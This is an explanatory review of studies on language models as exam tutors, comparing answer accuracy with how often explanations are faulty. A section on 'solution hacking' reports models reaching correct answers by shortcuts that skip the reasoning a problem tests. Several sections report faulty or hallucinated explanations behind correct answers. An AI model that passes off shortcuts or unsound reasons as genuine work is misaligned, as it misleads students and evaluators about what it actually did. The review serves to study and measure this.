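# Can language models tutor certification students? Answer accuracy and the reliability of explanations

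## What does a model tutor do, and how well does it answer exam questions?

People must pass a licensing exam before they can legally practise a profession such as medicine or public accounting. Passing a certification exam shows knowledge of a field such as finance, computer networking or software testing, but is not a legal requirement for working in it. Both kinds of exam rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to mark and give every candidate the same task. To prepare, candidates work through banks of practice questions, compare their answers with the official ones and read the accompanying explanations. They do much of this alone, and often have no teacher to ask when they cannot follow an explanation.

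Large language models now fill part of that gap. A large language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and generates text in response to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. As a *model tutor*, it answers a student's questions and explains exam material in real time, either in a study app or in an ordinary chat window where the student has pasted a question. Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), who are hospital doctors, write in *Artificial Professionalism* that doctors applying for specialty training in the United Kingdom increasingly use public models in this informal way. They mention this as background and don't give a count.

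### The parts of an exam question

An *item* is one exam question with its answer options. The *stem* states the problem, the *answer key* lists the correct option or options, and the *distractors* are wrong options written to look plausible. Publishers of practice material often add a rationale, which says why the correct option is right and, in the better question banks, why each distractor is wrong. Here, *explanation* means any text of this kind, whether a publisher or a model wrote it.

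Multiple-choice exams vary in format. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,198 practice questions for two finance qualifications, the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme and the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification. The CFA questions have three options, so a blind guess succeeds a third of the time, and the FRM questions have four. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's national medical exam, where most questions have five options and some require candidates to choose two or three. About ten of the exam's 400 questions contain "taboo" options, and a candidate who picks more than three of these fails whatever their score. Many exams also group several questions under a shared case description, table or image, and the individual questions make little sense without it.

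### One item through a tutoring exchange

A corporate finance question shows how an exchange with a model tutor can go. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the questions that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, got wrong. It concerns the first proposition of the economists Modigliani and Miller, which holds that, without taxes, a company's total value does not depend on how it splits its funding between debt and shares. The candidate must pick the most accurate of three statements. Option A is that a company can create value by changing the split. Option B is that any rise in the cost of equity (the return that shareholders require) must exactly offset the greater use of cheaper debt. Option C is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt grows, to make up for the added risk.

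Suppose a candidate picks A, learns from the answer key that C is correct, and pastes the question into a chat window to find out why. GPT-5 chose B. Its explanation was that A contradicts the proposition, while B follows from it because the average cost of the company's funding stays constant, so more expensive equity must cancel the benefit of cheaper debt. It described C as true but part of Modigliani and Miller's second proposition. The publisher's rationale is instead that the financing mix cannot create value, added debt makes the shares riskier, and shareholders therefore want a higher return.

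Faced with two authorities that disagree, the candidate might ask the tutor to show with numbers why the offset has to be exact. A sound reply would start from the average cost of capital, in which each source of funding counts according to its share of the total:

average cost = (debt share × cost of debt) + (equity share × cost of equity)

A company without debt whose shareholders require 10% has an average cost of capital of 10%. If it replaces half of its equity with debt at 5% and the average stays at 10%, the new cost of equity *r* must satisfy 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × *r* = 10%. This gives *r* = 15%, so the extra return to shareholders offsets the whole saving on the debt.

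The answer, the explanation and the student's learning can each succeed or fail separately here. The model's answer was wrong according to the key, but its explanation was largely sound. Patel and colleagues say it got the facts about company value and shareholder risk right but picked the wrong statement as the most accurate. Given the arithmetic above, option B is hard to call false, and a lecturer might well defend it. The candidate may come away understanding the theorem better and still lose the mark, or may memorise the letter C and be unable to answer when the next item puts the same point in other words.

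*Answer accuracy* is the share of items on which the model picks the option in the answer key. *Explanation reliability* is the share of explanations whose facts and reasoning are correct and sufficient for the item. Learning can be measured only by what the student can do later without the tutor. A right option with a wrong explanation is more troubling than the reverse, which occurred in the Modigliani-Miller example. There, a candidate with the answer key can see that GPT-5 wrongly chose B and be on guard, but a correct choice would not alert them to a flawed explanation.

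### From stored hints to chatbots

Before language models, tutoring programs stored hints that teachers or developers had written for each problem and displayed the one that matched the student's mistake. An editor could check every hint before a student saw it, but the program could not help with questions its makers had not anticipated.

Language models were used in tutoring a few years before ChatGPT, with modest results. García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and Somoza-López (2024), in *A review on the use of large language models as virtual tutors*, searched the literature from 2020 to early 2023 and kept 29 of 342 studies. Most described virtual assistants or programs that generate questions, and the most common model was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. One system in the review generated support messages for students from the chat logs of human tutors. Human reviewers judged 75% of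 the messages relevant, but the messages harmed the students' learning. After OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022, students could paste any question into a general-purpose chatbot and get an explanation, without a teacher setting it up or anyone checking the explanation first.

### Answer accuracy by field

Medicine has some of the highest scores. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues tested four models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese medical exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 97.2% correct, and Grok-4 lowest, with 95.6%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored just above 96%. None of the differences was statistically significant. All four models passed, and none chose a taboo option. They scored around 290 on the 300-point main part of the exam, while a Japanese preparatory school put the 2025 student average at about 230. The same research group had measured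 GPT-4o at 89.2% in 2024, and GPT-4 had averaged about 81% across several countries' licensing exams.

On the 133 questions that fewer than 70% of medical students answer correctly, the models' accuracy fell to between 87.2% and 93.2%. The two most common errors were misreading images and choosing several options when the exam allowed only one. When the models chose several options, the correct one was always among them, which suggests careless reading of the instructions more than gaps in medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues adopt 95% as the accuracy a model needs to be a dependable source for medical education, but that threshold applies only to answers. Two reviewers read only the explanations that accompanied wrong answers, so the study did not check the explanations for correct answers, which made up 95% or more of the total.

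Scores on the CFA exams in finance have risen quickly. Level I consists of independent questions, Level II of questions grouped around cases, and Level III of portfolio decisions. Patel and colleagues tested models on mock exams with 980 questions in all, in which half of Level III required written answers. At Level I, GPT-4 scored 73.3% and Gemini 3.0 Pro, a November 2025 model, scored 97.6% under the same prompt. The best scores at the higher levels were 94.3% at Level II, by GPT-5, and 86.4% on the multiple-choice part of Level III, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calculation is largely no longer the obstacle. At Level II, the strongest models made no mistakes in quantitative methods or economics but missed 17% to 21% of the ethics questions, which require candidates to apply rules on consent and disclosure to a complicated situation. Those percentages reflect only four or five errors out of 24, so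 they are weak evidence that ethics is harder for the models.

Lin and colleagues obtained lower figures from newer models: 85.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol across 10,198 CFA and FRM items. The scores were lower partly because 2,573 of the items lacked their shared case text, table or image, not because the models had become worse. A correct answer to those items required luck, prior exposure or a reconstruction from partial cues. Accuracy was lowest on Level II, which uses cases, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.7%, compared with 91.0% on Level I. Missing context does not explain every error, since all 17 models failed on the same 188 items, 47 of which were complete. On 41 items every model chose the same wrong option, so either the models make the same error there or the answer key is wrong. In both cases, a candidate who checks one model against another will find that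 they agree and may take this as confirmation.

Scores have varied more on information technology exams. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on questions from Cisco's networking certifications, two programmes of the security vendor Fortinet, and ISA/IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5% on the Cisco questions, well above the typical pass mark of about 80%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed that mark on ISA/IEC 62443, with 81.1%. Its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 73.6%, but the set has only 53 questions, so the difference is four answers. No model scored above 62.4% on the Fortinet questions about configuring the company's own products.

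Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on questions for the CCNA, Cisco's entry-level exam, in *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?*. The model correctly answered 87.4% of single-answer questions and 81.8% of questions with two right answers. It did better on recall (91.1%) than on questions that call for application or analysis (79.0%). The team also asked it 50 questions 50 times each. For 43 of them, it gave the same answer at least 75% of the time, and 35 of those stable answers were right. Only one of the seven unstable answers was right. Asking again is therefore an easy check for a student, but it would have missed the eight stable errors.

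The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) publishes sample exams with answers and explanations, which makes software testing an unusually convenient subject for studying model tutors. Ngo, Duong and colleagues (2025) collected 1,145 of these questions for *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Software Testing Education*. OpenAI's o3 answered 82.75% correctly on average and passed all 23 exams in the main test, while the older GPT-3.5 scored between 51% and 57%, depending on the prompt. The better prompt told the model to act as a certified ISTQB trainer, justify its choice, address the other options and keep to the official syllabus. Ngo and colleagues recommend o3 as a virtual tutor, though not as a replacement for human educators. However, passing is weak evidence that a model can tutor well, because most of these exams require only about 65% and o3 still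 got roughly one question in six wrong.

Many of these figures understate present accuracy because they come from models from 2025 or earlier. The most recent study, *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), tested 12 models on 321 questions from six Japanese finance exams held between May and August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% overall and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. Both scored 96% or more on five of the six exams, even though 128 of the questions require a written answer, from a single figure to a full essay. On the tax accountant exam, which consists entirely of essays and long calculations, they scored 79.4% and 73.7%.

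| Exam | Questions | Best model tested | Accuracy | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese medical exam | 793 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | Liu and colleagues, February 2026 |
| CFA Level I, mock exams | 540 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6% | Patel and colleagues, December 2025 |
| CFA Level II, mock exams | 176 | GPT-5 | 94.3% | Patel and colleagues, December 2025 |
| CFA Level III, multiple choice | 132 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | Patel and colleagues, December 2025 |
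| CFA and FRM practice items | 10,198 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.3% | Lin and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Six Japanese finance exams | 321 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Cisco networking | 200 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | Keppler and colleagues, April 2026 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | Keppler and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Fortinet product configuration | 141 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 | 62.4% | Keppler and colleagues, April 2026 |
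| ISTQB software testing | 23 exams | o3 | 82.75% | Ngo and colleagues, October 2025 |

These are the best results in each test, and a student may be using a weaker model. On the Japanese finance exams, the strongest model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4%, and the weakest of the 12 scored 50.9%. The top score also came at the highest reasoning setting, where Claude Fable 5 cost about 55 cents a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.8% at 2.5 cents a question.

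### Limits of the percentages

Questions with images are the most obvious omission. Xiao and colleagues dropped them from a bank of 380 CCNA practice questions, which left 199, little more than half. Keppler and colleagues also excluded images, along with drag-and-drop tasks. On the Japanese medical exam, where images were included, the gap was modest. The four models scored between 91.1% and 96.1% on image questions, against 97.1% to 97.6% on text. But they repeatedly confused left and right on X-rays and CT scans, a mistake that a beginner could easily pick up.

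A high average can also hide low scores on material that is rare in training data. Web text contains a lot about general networking and medicine but much less about one vendor's menus or the clauses of an industrial standard, which is the most likely reason for the low Fortinet scores. The exam that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires of reactor operators is an extreme case. An open model with 31 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 51.94% on it before any adaptation. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to how few regulatory and vendor documents appear in training data.

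Recent changes in the law can also cause errors, because a model may have learned a rule that no longer applies. Sugiura and colleagues guarded against this by stating the exam date and the date of the law in force in every prompt. A student who only pastes in a question supplies neither date. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of error in their test. Typically, the models stated the purpose of a provision correctly but could not reproduce the requirements it lists.

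Web access helps with this. When the models could run calculations and search the web, most often the Japanese government's database of statutes, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 93.6% to 97.3% and that of the much weaker GLM 5.3 Flash rose from 57.7% to 87.6%. Extra material does not always help, however. Lin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 financial formulas retrieved for each question, which corrected 505 wrong answers but made 538 right ones wrong. Looking things up seems to help when the model lacks a fact and to distract it otherwise.

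A model trained on an exam question may recall the answer instead of working it out, which could inflate its score. The Japanese medical exam allows a partial test of this, because its 2025 questions became public only after the reported end of all four models' training data, while its 2019 questions had been available for years. No model scored significantly better on the older set, so exposure does not account for the results above 95% on this exam. The risk is greater for Keppler and colleagues, who took their questions from public websites where candidates share exam material. Patel and colleagues used newer questions from behind a paywall but could not rule out that paraphrases had leaked. Sugiura and colleagues used exams newer than every reported training cutoff, but this does not guarantee that the models had not seen the questions, because most developers report no cutoff.

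Scores on individual questions are also a poor guide to performance on longer tasks. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* criticizes most evaluations for treating clinical questions as isolated data points, although a doctor makes a chain of linked decisions from symptoms to treatment. If a model answers each question correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five questions of a linked case right only about 82% of the time (0.96 to the fifth power). *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* also questions whether a model's score on Spain's January 2026 specialty exams means what a person's would. A student who scores 97% can usually explain the material, but concluding the same about a model requires separate evidence.

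The exam scores rarely come with explanations. The record results at CFA Levels I and II, 97.6% and 94.3%, both came from a prompt that told the model to give only the letter of the correct option.

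## How often is the explanation wrong when the answer is right?

Once a model has to explain its choice as well as make it, every item can turn out in one of four ways.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | The student sees the correct option and a valid reason for it | The student sees the correct option and a false reason, and the answer key gives no warning |
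| Answer wrong | The student reads sound material attached to the wrong option | Both are wrong, but the answer key shows that something is amiss |

The *gap* is the share of correct answers that come with a faulty explanation. Answer accuracy doesn't measure the gap, because it only separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

If a tutor answers 180 of 200 practice items correctly, but 15% of those correct answers carry a wrong reason, the student reads 27 faulty explanations alongside correct answers. If all 20 wrong answers also come with misleading explanations, 47 of the 200 explanations are faulty. That is almost one in four, while a student who knew only the tutor's 90% score might expect one in ten. Checking the answers against the key would identify the 20 wrong answers, but it would not reveal any of the 27 faulty explanations that came with correct ones.

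In general, if *a* is the tutor's accuracy, *g* the gap and *m* the share of wrong answers whose explanations mislead, then

faulty share of all explanations = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

Higher accuracy reduces only the number of faulty explanations that come with wrong answers. If the tutor's accuracy rose to 97% and 15% of its correct answers still had faulty explanations, the student would read 29 faulty explanations with correct answers and only six with wrong ones. The 15% is illustrative. Measured values range from below 1% to above 60%, depending on the model, the questions and the definition of a fault.

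### An early attempt to score explanations

In 2023, researchers had expert explanations but no good way to grade a model's explanations against them. CMExam is a set of 68,119 questions from China's medical licensing exam, 85% of which have written solutions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) scored models' explanations by counting the words and phrases they shared with these solutions. GPT-4 answered 61.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 71.6% for human volunteers, but its explanations scored 0.17 on one such measure, which runs from 0 to 100. Vicuna, a small model that answered only 5% of the questions correctly, scored 20.15.

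Yet the team found GPT-4's explanations concise and sensible, and Vicuna's repetitive. GPT-4 probably scored so low because its explanations were short. The team concluded that word overlap was not enough to judge whether an explanation is reasonable, and planned to use human reviewers instead.

### Small open models on the Spanish residency exam

Measuring the gap directly requires reading the explanations behind correct answers. A 2024 study did this for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and found flawed reasoning behind more than a third of its correct answers to medical image questions. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and reports a similar test on the MIR, the exam that ranks Spanish medical graduates for specialty training.

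The study tested four models that a hospital could run on its own hardware: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Across eight years of exams, the models answered between 62% and 76% of 1,552 questions correctly. In the two years with published ranking data, the scores of the three larger models would have let a candidate choose from at least 41 of about 45 specialties.

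To check the reasons, the team needed questions on which a doctor had explained the wrong options as well as the right one. It found 123 with a published commentary on at least two options. On 15 of these, the doctor's answer differed from the official key, so the team dropped them and kept 108. For every option, the model had to state whether it was the one to mark and give a one-sentence clinical reason. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then compared each reason with the doctor's text and gave it one of three labels:

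- "same", if it gave the doctor's key reason
- "valid", if it gave a different reason that was clinically correct and sufficient
- "wrong", if it was clinically wrong, unsupported, irrelevant or too vague, or argued for the wrong verdict

A correct answer counted as right for the wrong reason if the model had rejected at least one distractor with a reason labelled "wrong".

| Model | Correct answers graded | Share with a wrongly rejected distractor | 95% interval |
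|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% |

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. For example, 13% of 67 is nine answers. The smallest model did significantly worse than the two largest, and no other difference was statistically significant. Extra medical training did not measurably improve MedGemma's reasons.

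One question describes an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease and newly clubbed (swollen) fingertips, and asks for the most plausible cause. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer. It rejected another option, pulmonary fibrosis, because fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause. In the commentary, the doctor rules it out because the other conditions can also cause clubbing, but not so suddenly. A student who believed MedGemma's reason would get this question right but might miss a later one about a patient with fibrosis and clubbed fingers.

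The grading model also made mistakes. In another question, about a patient with advanced diabetic kidney disease, one false option is that heavy protein loss in the urine is unlikely. Gemma rejected it because such loss is common at that stage, which is also the doctor's reason. The grader labelled Gemma's reason "wrong", and did the same to two of the other three models. Marking sound reasons wrong when they contradict a negatively worded option inflates the rate of wrong explanations for every model. No doctor has checked a sample of the grades, so the size of the effect is unknown.

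Under this measure, a single bad sentence about any distractor counts against the whole answer, and an item usually has three distractors. If each of the three reasons had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of items would contain at least one wrong reason. This strictness seems fair for a student who reads every line. However, the measure misses errors in the reason given for the correct option.

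The models' confidence did not help identify correct answers that had a wrong reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence in these answers was between 0.004 lower and 0.020 higher than in correct answers with sound reasons.

Asking for reasons also changed the models' answers. On the same 108 questions, three models were 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate when they had to justify every option than when they gave only the number of their answer. Gemma-3-27B dropped more, from 77% to 62%. At least for small models, accuracy on answer-only prompts can overstate how often a tutor that explains its answers will be right.

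Images made no measurable difference to Gemma-3-27B's accuracy. On 171 questions with a clinical image, it scored 67.8% with the right image, 69.6% with none and 67.3% with an image from another question. When a model like this explains a correct answer by describing a scan, the description may have contributed nothing to the answer.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports far higher rates for three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics, school science and questions that require combining facts from several articles. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, had flawed reasoning. In one example, a model calculates 15% of 80 as 80 × 0.2 = 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two mistakes cancel out and 12 is the right answer.

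These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. Three language models graded each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani counted an answer as flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8. An answer whose only error is one completely wrong step therefore counts as flawed if it has four steps (0.75) but not if it has five (0.8). A two-step answer counts as flawed if just one step is partly wrong. The rates show that small models often make mistakes on the way to a correct answer, but can't be compared with the MIR figures.

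### A stronger model on four Spanish exams

Students who use a leading commercial model get better explanations than these, though the evidence is limited. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* covers Spain's January 2026 specialty exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, with 839 valid items in all. The team tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort did best, with 795 correct answers (94.8%). It missed only one of the 203 medical items but almost a tenth of the nursing items.

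The team then audited a sample of GPT-5.2's correct answers at that setting, about 60 from each exam. Claude Opus used a human-written rubric to label 238 explanations. It labelled 220 "faithful" (92.4%), 15 partially faithful and two unfaithful, and could not verify one. It found a false statement in two explanations. An explanation is normally called *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Claude Opus saw only the written text, so it could not determine this, and its labels are better read as judgments of whether each explanation supports the answer.

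Two of the 238 explanations (0.8%) contained a false statement, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 3%. A broader count, which includes every explanation the judge did not label fully faithful, gives 18 (7.6%). These included two of 60 explanations in medicine and nine of 59 in nursing. One possible reason for the difference is that the rubric was written with a physician examiner in mind.

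A second judge, Claude Sonnet, labelled almost all the same explanations. Its agreement with Opus on faithfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is modest for two models from the same company, and no clinician reviewed the labels. Based on the audit, GPT-5.2's rate seems unlikely to be as high as the small models' 13% to 38%, but it is unclear whether the true rate is nearer 1% or 8%.

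### Does reasoning before answering help?

GPT-5.2 is a *reasoning model*, which can work through a problem in intermediate text before it replies. The MIR study used models that answered directly, including Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off. But the two Spanish studies also differ in model size, grader and definition of a fault, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

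*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) provides a better comparison. It tests GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, using 4,618 definitions from an international standard vocabulary and a false version of each. The vocabulary is broadly compatible with the glossary of the ISTQB software testing board. Some false versions omit an essential phrase. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and the false version omits the neural network. Others replace a key term with a similar but incorrect word.

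Each model had to judge whether a definition was correct and explain why. The researchers read 200 responses from each model and sorted them by whether the answer was right and whether the explanation was right. The percentages below are shares of correct answers, each based on 50 responses.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong explanation when accepting a true definition | Wrong explanation when rejecting a false one |
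|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 16% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Off | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 2% | 0% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave faulty explanations for some of its correct answers. With reasoning, it gave none in 50, though the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Its accuracy on false definitions was almost the same with reasoning (96.1%) as without (96.2%), so comparing the two versions on that score alone would miss the improvement in the explanations.

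Reasoning appears to narrow the gap between answer accuracy and explanation accuracy for a given model, but whether a model reasons is a poor guide to how it compares with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, and 12% to 20% of its correct answers still had a wrong explanation. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost no wrong explanations with its correct answers.

The task also differs from a certification exam, and most of the models strongly tended to judge definitions false. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 rejected 84% of the true definitions. A model that rejects nearly every definition will catch nearly all the false ones, but it will sometimes justify the verdict with an invented flaw instead of the real one. This way of reaching a right answer with a wrong explanation is less likely on an ordinary exam question with one correct option.

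### Shortcuts in difficult science problems

The gap is much larger for the best models when the problems are very hard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *solution hacking*, where a solution reaches the correct answer by a shortcut that skips the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. The shortcuts include searching numerically, extending a pattern from a few cases, and recalling a likely formula or answer and checking only that it fits.

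One problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. The answer was correct and the solution contained nothing false, but it used none of the number theory that the problem called for. Trying candidate answers is legitimate if the problem allows it and the search covers every possibility, so a different method is not in itself a shortcut.

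Specialists with doctorates in mathematics, physics and chemistry labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution, and judged 35% to be shortcuts. The team had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this figure doesn't estimate how common shortcuts are. The team used the labels to tune a panel of three language models, which then examined 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition and research-level problems. Among the answers that earned credit, the panel flagged the smallest share for Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.2%) and the largest for GPT-4.1 (44.1%), an older model included as a weak reference. It flagged 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

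Compared with the specialists, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore present their rates as lower bounds. The rates are lower bounds for their labelled sample, but not necessarily elsewhere, because with those error rates misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of the solutions are shortcuts. For a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the panel could just as well have flagged too many solutions.

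The increase with difficulty is more certain. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The team also told three strong models to derive their answers or admit that they could not. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the share of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, but the share of correct and properly derived answers also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. In most of these cases, the model apparently had no proper derivation to give.

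Unlike these problems, many certification items test whether the candidate knows a fact, a rule or a definition, and recalling it is the intended method. In the audit of GPT-5.2's explanations, the judge classed 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning. Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut excludes eliminating printed answer options, which is ordinary exam technique. The 2.2% rate on textbook problems is therefore a better guide to most certification items than the rates on research-level problems.

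Calculation items are the most likely exception. A model can put each of the three answer options into a bond-pricing formula and choose the one that fits. The student then learns the correct answer and a useful exam trick, but still cannot solve the problem without the options.

### When the answer is wrong

The hallucination rates in *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Andrei, Giet and colleagues, 2026) are among the most alarming figures on model explanations, but they do not measure how often an explanation is wrong when the answer is right. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 437 questions from European anaesthesiology exams. The models' average scores ranged from 86% to 94%, and hallucination rates ranged from 11%, for Claude on a French exam for nurse anaesthetists, to 20.1%,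 for Grok on the European diploma.

The design does not support that conclusion because the two examiners classified hallucinations only where a model's answer was not fully correct. They counted false or invented medical claims as hallucinations, but not confusion over ambiguous or complex wording. The 11% to 20.1% therefore excludes any hallucinations in the explanations behind fully correct answers. Liu and colleagues applied the same restriction in their study of the Japanese medical exam.

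Each question has four to six options, any number of which may be correct. The model earns credit for every option it classifies correctly, so it can have a high average despite many hallucinations. On the diploma questions, Claude averaged 89%, but the examiners recorded hallucinations on 36 of its 219 answers and confusion on 51. If no answer received both labels, Claude misjudged at least one option on about 40% of the questions. Andrei and colleagues warn that a student may meet false information in one in every five to ten queries. Because they left out the fully correct answers, the true figure could be higher.

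A wrong answer can be hard to recognise from its explanation. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a smaller and a larger Qwen model answer the same medical question with equally fluent explanations of the same length. The explanations differ on a single anatomical fact, which decides the answer. According to the study, wrong answers usually come from orderly steps that start from a false premise.

An explanation can also give accurate medical information without answering the question. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* includes an item about a pregnant woman whose blood contains antibodies that could attack the fetus's red blood cells. GPT-4o recommended an ultrasound scan to look for anaemia in the fetus and explained why such scans are useful. The correct option was to find out the father's blood group first. The reviewers attributed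 the error to GPT-4o ignoring a statement in the question.

The reverse of the gap, a sound explanation with a wrong choice, shows up most clearly in finance. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, tested three OpenAI models on 1,560 questions from official CFA mock exams, giving them relevant passages from the curriculum. They sorted the wrong answers into four categories:

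- *Knowledge errors*: the model lacks a concept, misunderstands it or uses the wrong formula.
- *Reasoning errors*: it has the knowledge but misreads the question, draws a wrong inference or invents information.
- *Calculation errors*: it uses the right formula but gets the arithmetic or a comparison wrong.
- *Inconsistency errors*: its thinking is entirely correct, but it picks the wrong option.

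Inconsistency accounted for 55 of GPT-4o's 185 errors at Level I (30%), 46 of 174 at Level II (26%) and 10 of 69 at Level III (14%). These cases made up between 5% and 10% of all questions. o1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, had only three cases each at Level I and none at the higher levels. The required format may have contributed to GPT-4o's errors, since the model had to choose a letter before writing its explanation.

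Newer models still give sound explanations with wrong answers when they must judge how strict to be. In 62% of the cases where GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrongly rejected a true definition in Ejaz and colleagues' test, its criticism was accurate but required more precision than the standard does. Claude Opus 4.6 erred by being too lenient. In 62% of the cases where it accepted a false definition, it addressed the flaw but treated it as unimportant.

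For some models, it is therefore too pessimistic to assume that all 20 wrong answers in the 200-item example mislead the student. If 30% of those answers came with sound explanations, as for GPT-4o at CFA Level I, the student would read 41 faulty explanations instead of 47. An answer may also be marked wrong because the item or answer key is flawed. The judge attributed 12 of the 253 wrong answers in the audit of the four Spanish exams to such flaws.

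### Why the rates differ

The studies that examined correct answers give figures so far apart that an average of them would mean little.

| Study | Models | What counts as a fault | Grader | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Four open models, 8 to 27 billion parameters | A distractor rejected for a wrong reason | One language model | 13–38% |
| *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* | GPT-5.2, highest effort | A false statement, or any label short of "faithful" | Language models | 0.8% or 7.6% |
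| Ejaz and colleagues | Six model versions | A wrong justification for a true-or-false verdict | People | 0–20% |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models | A shortcut in place of the derivation | Three language models, tuned on experts' labels | 8.2–44.1% |
| Advani | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | An average step score below 0.8 | Three language models | 50–69% |

The definition of a fault matters most, and it alone produces a ninefold difference between the two estimates for GPT-5.2, which come from the same 238 explanations and the same judge. Counting only false statements is the narrowest definition and the easiest to defend, but a true explanation can still be useless to a student if it leaves out the step that decides the answer. Longer explanations also give a strict grader more to object to, which Advani suggests is one reason Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest fault rate of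 the three small models despite being relatively strong.

Larger and newer models generally do better, but accuracy doesn't reliably predict how often a model's correct answers come with wrong explanations. In Ren and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 had similar accuracy (48.1% and 46.9%), but the panel flagged 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 11.0% of Kimi-K3's. A newer version can also do worse. Claude Opus 4.8 was less accurate than Opus 4.7 and took shortcuts more often.

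A correct answer is more likely to come with a wrong explanation when the item is difficult for the model, whether or not candidates find it difficult. On 147 of 828 items in the four Spanish exams, every model configuration chose the correct option, but fewer than half of the candidates who answered did. Students are especially likely to ask for help with such items, and the explanations may be quite reliable because the material is routine for the model. No study has yet compared how reliable explanations are on these items and on the rest.

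The graders made errors in both directions. Llama-3.3-70B marked some sound reasons as wrong, while Ren and colleagues' panel missed many shortcuts that specialists had found. Only the software terminology study had people judge all the explanations, and it did not use exam questions. None of the five studies had experts check how often a current leading model's explanations are wrong when its answers to certification questions are right, which is what a student most needs to know.

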